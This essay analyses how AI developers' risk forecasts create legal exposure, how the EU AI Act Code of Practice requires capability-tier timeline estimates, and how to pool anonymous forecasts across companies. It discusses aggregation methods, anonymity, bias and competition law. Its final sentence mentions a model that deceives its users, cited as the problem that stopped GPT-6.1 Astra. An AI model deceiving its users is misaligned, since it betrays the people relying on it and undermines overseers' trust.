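A developer that avoids estimating the probability of harm may still have to answer for that risk in court. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If the developer never made that comparison, the victims' lawyers will make it for the jury, using the developer's test results and staff messages, and can also argue that the company chose not to assess the risk.

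AI developers would struggle to claim that they never considered the risk, because their safety frameworks commit them to written assessments. In practice, they choose between calling the risk "very unlikely" and giving a percentage. "Very unlikely" is safer in one respect, because nobody can prove it wrong, but it also leaves jurors free to decide what the company must have meant.

A forecast's effect on a company's legal exposure depends largely on how the company responds. If a panel puts the risk at 15% and the company strengthens its filters until a second forecast puts it at 4%, the record is evidence that the company took care, but if it launches without changes, the same record helps the victims. Having lawyers commission the forecast offers only partial protection, because legal privilege covers requests for legal advice, not the underlying facts, and a court may decide that a forecast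 made for a launch decision was ordinary business.

Government agencies can also demand internal records before anybody has sued. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it would obviously be interested in a gap between what a company told customers and what its staff believed. A panel's forecast of a 15% risk would be damaging if the company had called the model safe, but a forecast of 1%, recorded before the launch by people who had done well on earlier questions, might be the best evidence that the company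 had meant what it said.

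## The European Union's plan for combined forecasts across developers

A developer that never writes down an estimate may avoid creating evidence that could be used against it in an American court, but it could be breaking a commitment in the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet the duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers that sign it to forecasting their own progress and lets them do so together.

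By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to the briefing *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed. The chapter's drafters assumed that just 5 to 15 companies would have models it covered. The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these rules, has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

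### The estimates in the Code

Signatories divide each major risk, such as hacking or biological weapons, into tiers based on what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may, but need not, draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

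METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a form that companies could fill in. For each risk, it has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until the next tier is crossed. A company that entered 4, 10 and 24 months for hacking would be forecasting a 10% chance of crossing the next tier within four months, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within 24.

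Measure 3.4 is much looser. It requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, but a company can comply by writing "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", neither of which could later be scored.

Under Measure 4.2, a company can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. Depending on the case, that means holding the model back, restricting access, or withdrawing it from the market, then adding protections and repeating the assessment. If the company in the example needs six months to build the next tier's protections, the timeline estimate implies a more than 10% chance that it will be late. The Code sets no figure for how likely a problem must be before it counts as foreseeable.

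Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". So a company whose models have repeatedly crossed tiers earlier than it predicted should leave a wider margin next time. This is about the closest these rules come to scoring forecasters, but it only works if someone keeps the old predictions.

### The March 2026 proposal

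The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. At its meeting on March 27, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute presented on combined forecasts. Under the suggested format, each company would answer the same questions twice a year, and an organiser would anonymise and combine the answers. Participants asked how often to do this and how it would relate to compliance. The AI Office promised a concrete approach.

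The EU does not appear to have published a combined forecast by early December. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on July 17, dealt with monitoring models after release, copyright, and "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) does not mention forecasting. The AI Office said companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These limits matter for the forecasting plan because, without them, a company could cite a 70% forecast that a rival will soon cross a risk tier as a reason to relax its own precautions.

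The AI Office has its own reasons to want the forecasts. When the Code came out, the chapter's drafters complained that it was "nobody's job" at the office to scan the frontier of AI development, and they recommended setting up a foresight unit. Twice-yearly answers from the leading companies would fill part of that gap.

A twice-yearly schedule also fits the companies' existing paperwork fairly well. OpenAI already checks every six months whether its safety report on its most capable models needs updating. But a forecast from June would have been badly out of date by Astra's launch in September.

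The public can see little of what companies have estimated so far. Under the Code, companies give the AI Office their full, unredacted frameworks but can publish just a summary. OpenAI's public summary describes its tiers but gives no dates for reaching the next ones. OpenAI may have given the AI Office dates privately.

### Different tiers with similar names

Published dates would still be hard to compare, because each company defines its own tiers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) takes its risk categories from the Code, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Google's own capability levels. The table sets OpenAI's two upper tiers beside METR's example for developers to show how much definitions can vary.

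| | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work by itself |
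| METR's example | Has a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours | Makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people |

Suppose one company expects to reach something like OpenAI's Tier 2 in six months, and another, already past that tier, expects to reach something like Tier 3 in 24 months. The average is 15 months, which isn't a forecast of either event.

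OpenAI may also have no higher hacking tier left to forecast. Its Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level that Astra reached in September, and the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI would have to define a Tier 4 before it could estimate a date for it. Its public summary has no defined tiers for harmful manipulation, which is the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

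Asking every company the same question, as the March format does, avoids most of this. The question could reasonably use METR's eight-hour hacking standard. Each company would then have to translate the answer into its own terms. For example, a company might put a 60% chance on having a model that meets the standard by June. If it thinks such a model would have a 50% chance of crossing its own tier, and a weaker model a 10% chance, then the overall chance of crossing is 34% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1).

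Translating benchmark scores into estimates of real-world harm is the weak step. METR warns that there is no clear mapping between the two, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological tests are already hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A common test also needs replacing often, because models may soon solve nearly all of it, as they did with Cybench.

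### The typical company or the first one

Under Measure 1.1, each company answers for its own models, and combining those answers can produce a misleading figure. Suppose five companies each give a 20% chance of crossing a common threshold within six months. The average is 20%, but the public is in danger once any one company crosses the threshold. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company crosses it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the companies all depend on the same breakthrough, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. It's impossible to tell from the answers alone which figure is closer.

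The organiser should therefore also ask each company when *any* developer will cross the threshold. All the companies would then be forecasting the same event, so the usual ways of combining forecasts would apply. The question would also cover Meta and other developers outside the exercise.

The combined forecast also depends on how the organiser averages the companies' ranges. Suppose company A gives 3, 6 and 12 months as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for that common event, and company B gives 12, 24 and 48. Averaging the dates at each percentile gives 7.5, 15 and 30 months, which puts the chance of the event within six months below 10%. Averaging the probabilities puts that chance above 25%, because A's forecast alone is 50%. A regulator who wants early warning should prefer the second method, because the combined forecast then still reflects A's concern.

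### Anonymity among a few companies

Anonymity would mostly protect companies from one another and from the public. The AI Office would still know each company's timeline estimates, because it receives the framework containing them within five business days after the framework is approved.

With so few participants, even an average can reveal one company's forecast. Suppose five companies expect to cross a threshold in 4, 10, 12, 15 and 24 months, and the organiser publishes the mean, 13 months. A sixth company then answers late, and the updated mean is 11.5 months. Anyone who saw both means can work out that the sixth company's forecast was four months (6 × 11.5 − 5 × 13).

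A median hides individual answers better. The original five have a median of 12 months, which would not change if the fastest company had said 11 months instead of four. But the median also hides the fastest company's answer, which a government preparing its defences needs most. Written reasons are even harder to disguise, since a remark about a particular training method or data centre could identify its author to every rival in the group.

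One compromise would be to publish only the median of the companies' forecasts about their own progress, but the full spread of their forecasts about the industry. A very early date for "any developer" might come from the leader or from a worried competitor, so it reveals less about the company that gave it. The organiser could keep the companies' reasons confidential and publish a summary in its own words. These measures may protect companies well enough in a group of 15, but they would be hard to defend in a group of five.

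### Reasons to name a late date

A company has several reasons to say that the next tier is far away. If it gives an early date, it would have to pay for protections sooner, may face questions from the AI Office, and could see the estimate used as evidence in a lawsuit. If the two fastest of the five companies each added six months to their honest estimates, the median would rise from 12 months to 15, and the earliest date would move from four months to ten. Forecasters have more often predicted AI progress too late than too early, so this deliberate error would add to an accidental one in the same direction.

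Some companies have the opposite motive, because an early date can impress investors. That only works if investors know which company gave the date, so anonymity removes much of the temptation to boast. It also makes candour safer, since nobody can hold an early answer against the company that gave it. Companies could therefore be more honest in their pooled answers than in their named ones. If the AI Office asked for both kinds of answer to the same question and the named dates were consistently later, it would have good reason to suspect that companies were officially giving later dates than they believed.

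The organiser could discourage bias by privately recording each company's forecasts and sending each company its score. This requires questions whose outcomes an outsider can measure. If a company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a tier, it can make a forecast of a late date come true by being slow to admit the crossing.

### Competition law

EU law forbids agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and exchanging confidential plans with rivals can count as such a practice. The date when a company expects to have a much stronger model is sensitive information. If the leading developer learned that nobody else would catch up for 18 months, it could delay its next launch or keep its prices high. People worried about safety might welcome the delay, but a competition authority might see harm to customers.

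The Code encourages companies to cooperate on assessing risk, including by agreeing to share information, but still requires them to comply with EU law when they do. The AI Office's involvement would help show that the exchange had a legitimate purpose, but some forms of exchange could still be unlawful.

The legal risk is much lower if an independent organiser collects the answers, no company sees another's answers, and everyone gets the combined result at the same time. Questions about dangerous abilities are also legally safer than questions about launch dates or prices. However, companies couldn't discuss their reasons, since the most worried company's information might be a trade secret. The organiser could privately question a company whose forecast is far from the others and pass on only what that company agreed to release.

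### What one company could learn

An industry-wide date would be most useful for estimating the risk if a company holds its model back. Suppose the chance of a serious attack over the next year is 4% if the company launches. Without the launch, it is 3.5% if a rival releases a similar model anyway and 0.5% if none does. If a rival release is 80% likely, the risk without the launch is 2.9%, so launching adds 1.1 percentage points. If a rival release is 20% likely, launching adds 2.9 points. At the two-point break-even used earlier, the company should launch in the first case and wait in the second.

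But the Code's question is about when a company will have a model, and a company can have a model without releasing it to everyone, as Mythos Preview showed. If a rival has an 80% chance of having a comparable model but only a 40% chance of releasing one widely, the launch adds 2.3 points and the company should wait after all. The organiser would have to ask about public access separately, which would bring the questions closer to the launch plans that competition lawyers worry about.

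The combined date could serve as a starting point for interpreting tests. Suppose it implies a 30% chance that a model finished this winter will be over the threshold, and a test flags 90% of models that are over and 10% of those that are not. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being over, and one that fails has a 79% chance. If the date implied a 10% chance instead, the figures would be about 1% and 50%. For the leading company, an industry-wide average would probably be too low a starting point, because most of the models in it would come from slower rivals. The date also can't show whether a particular model has crossed a tier, whether its filters will hold, or whether it deceives its users, the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.
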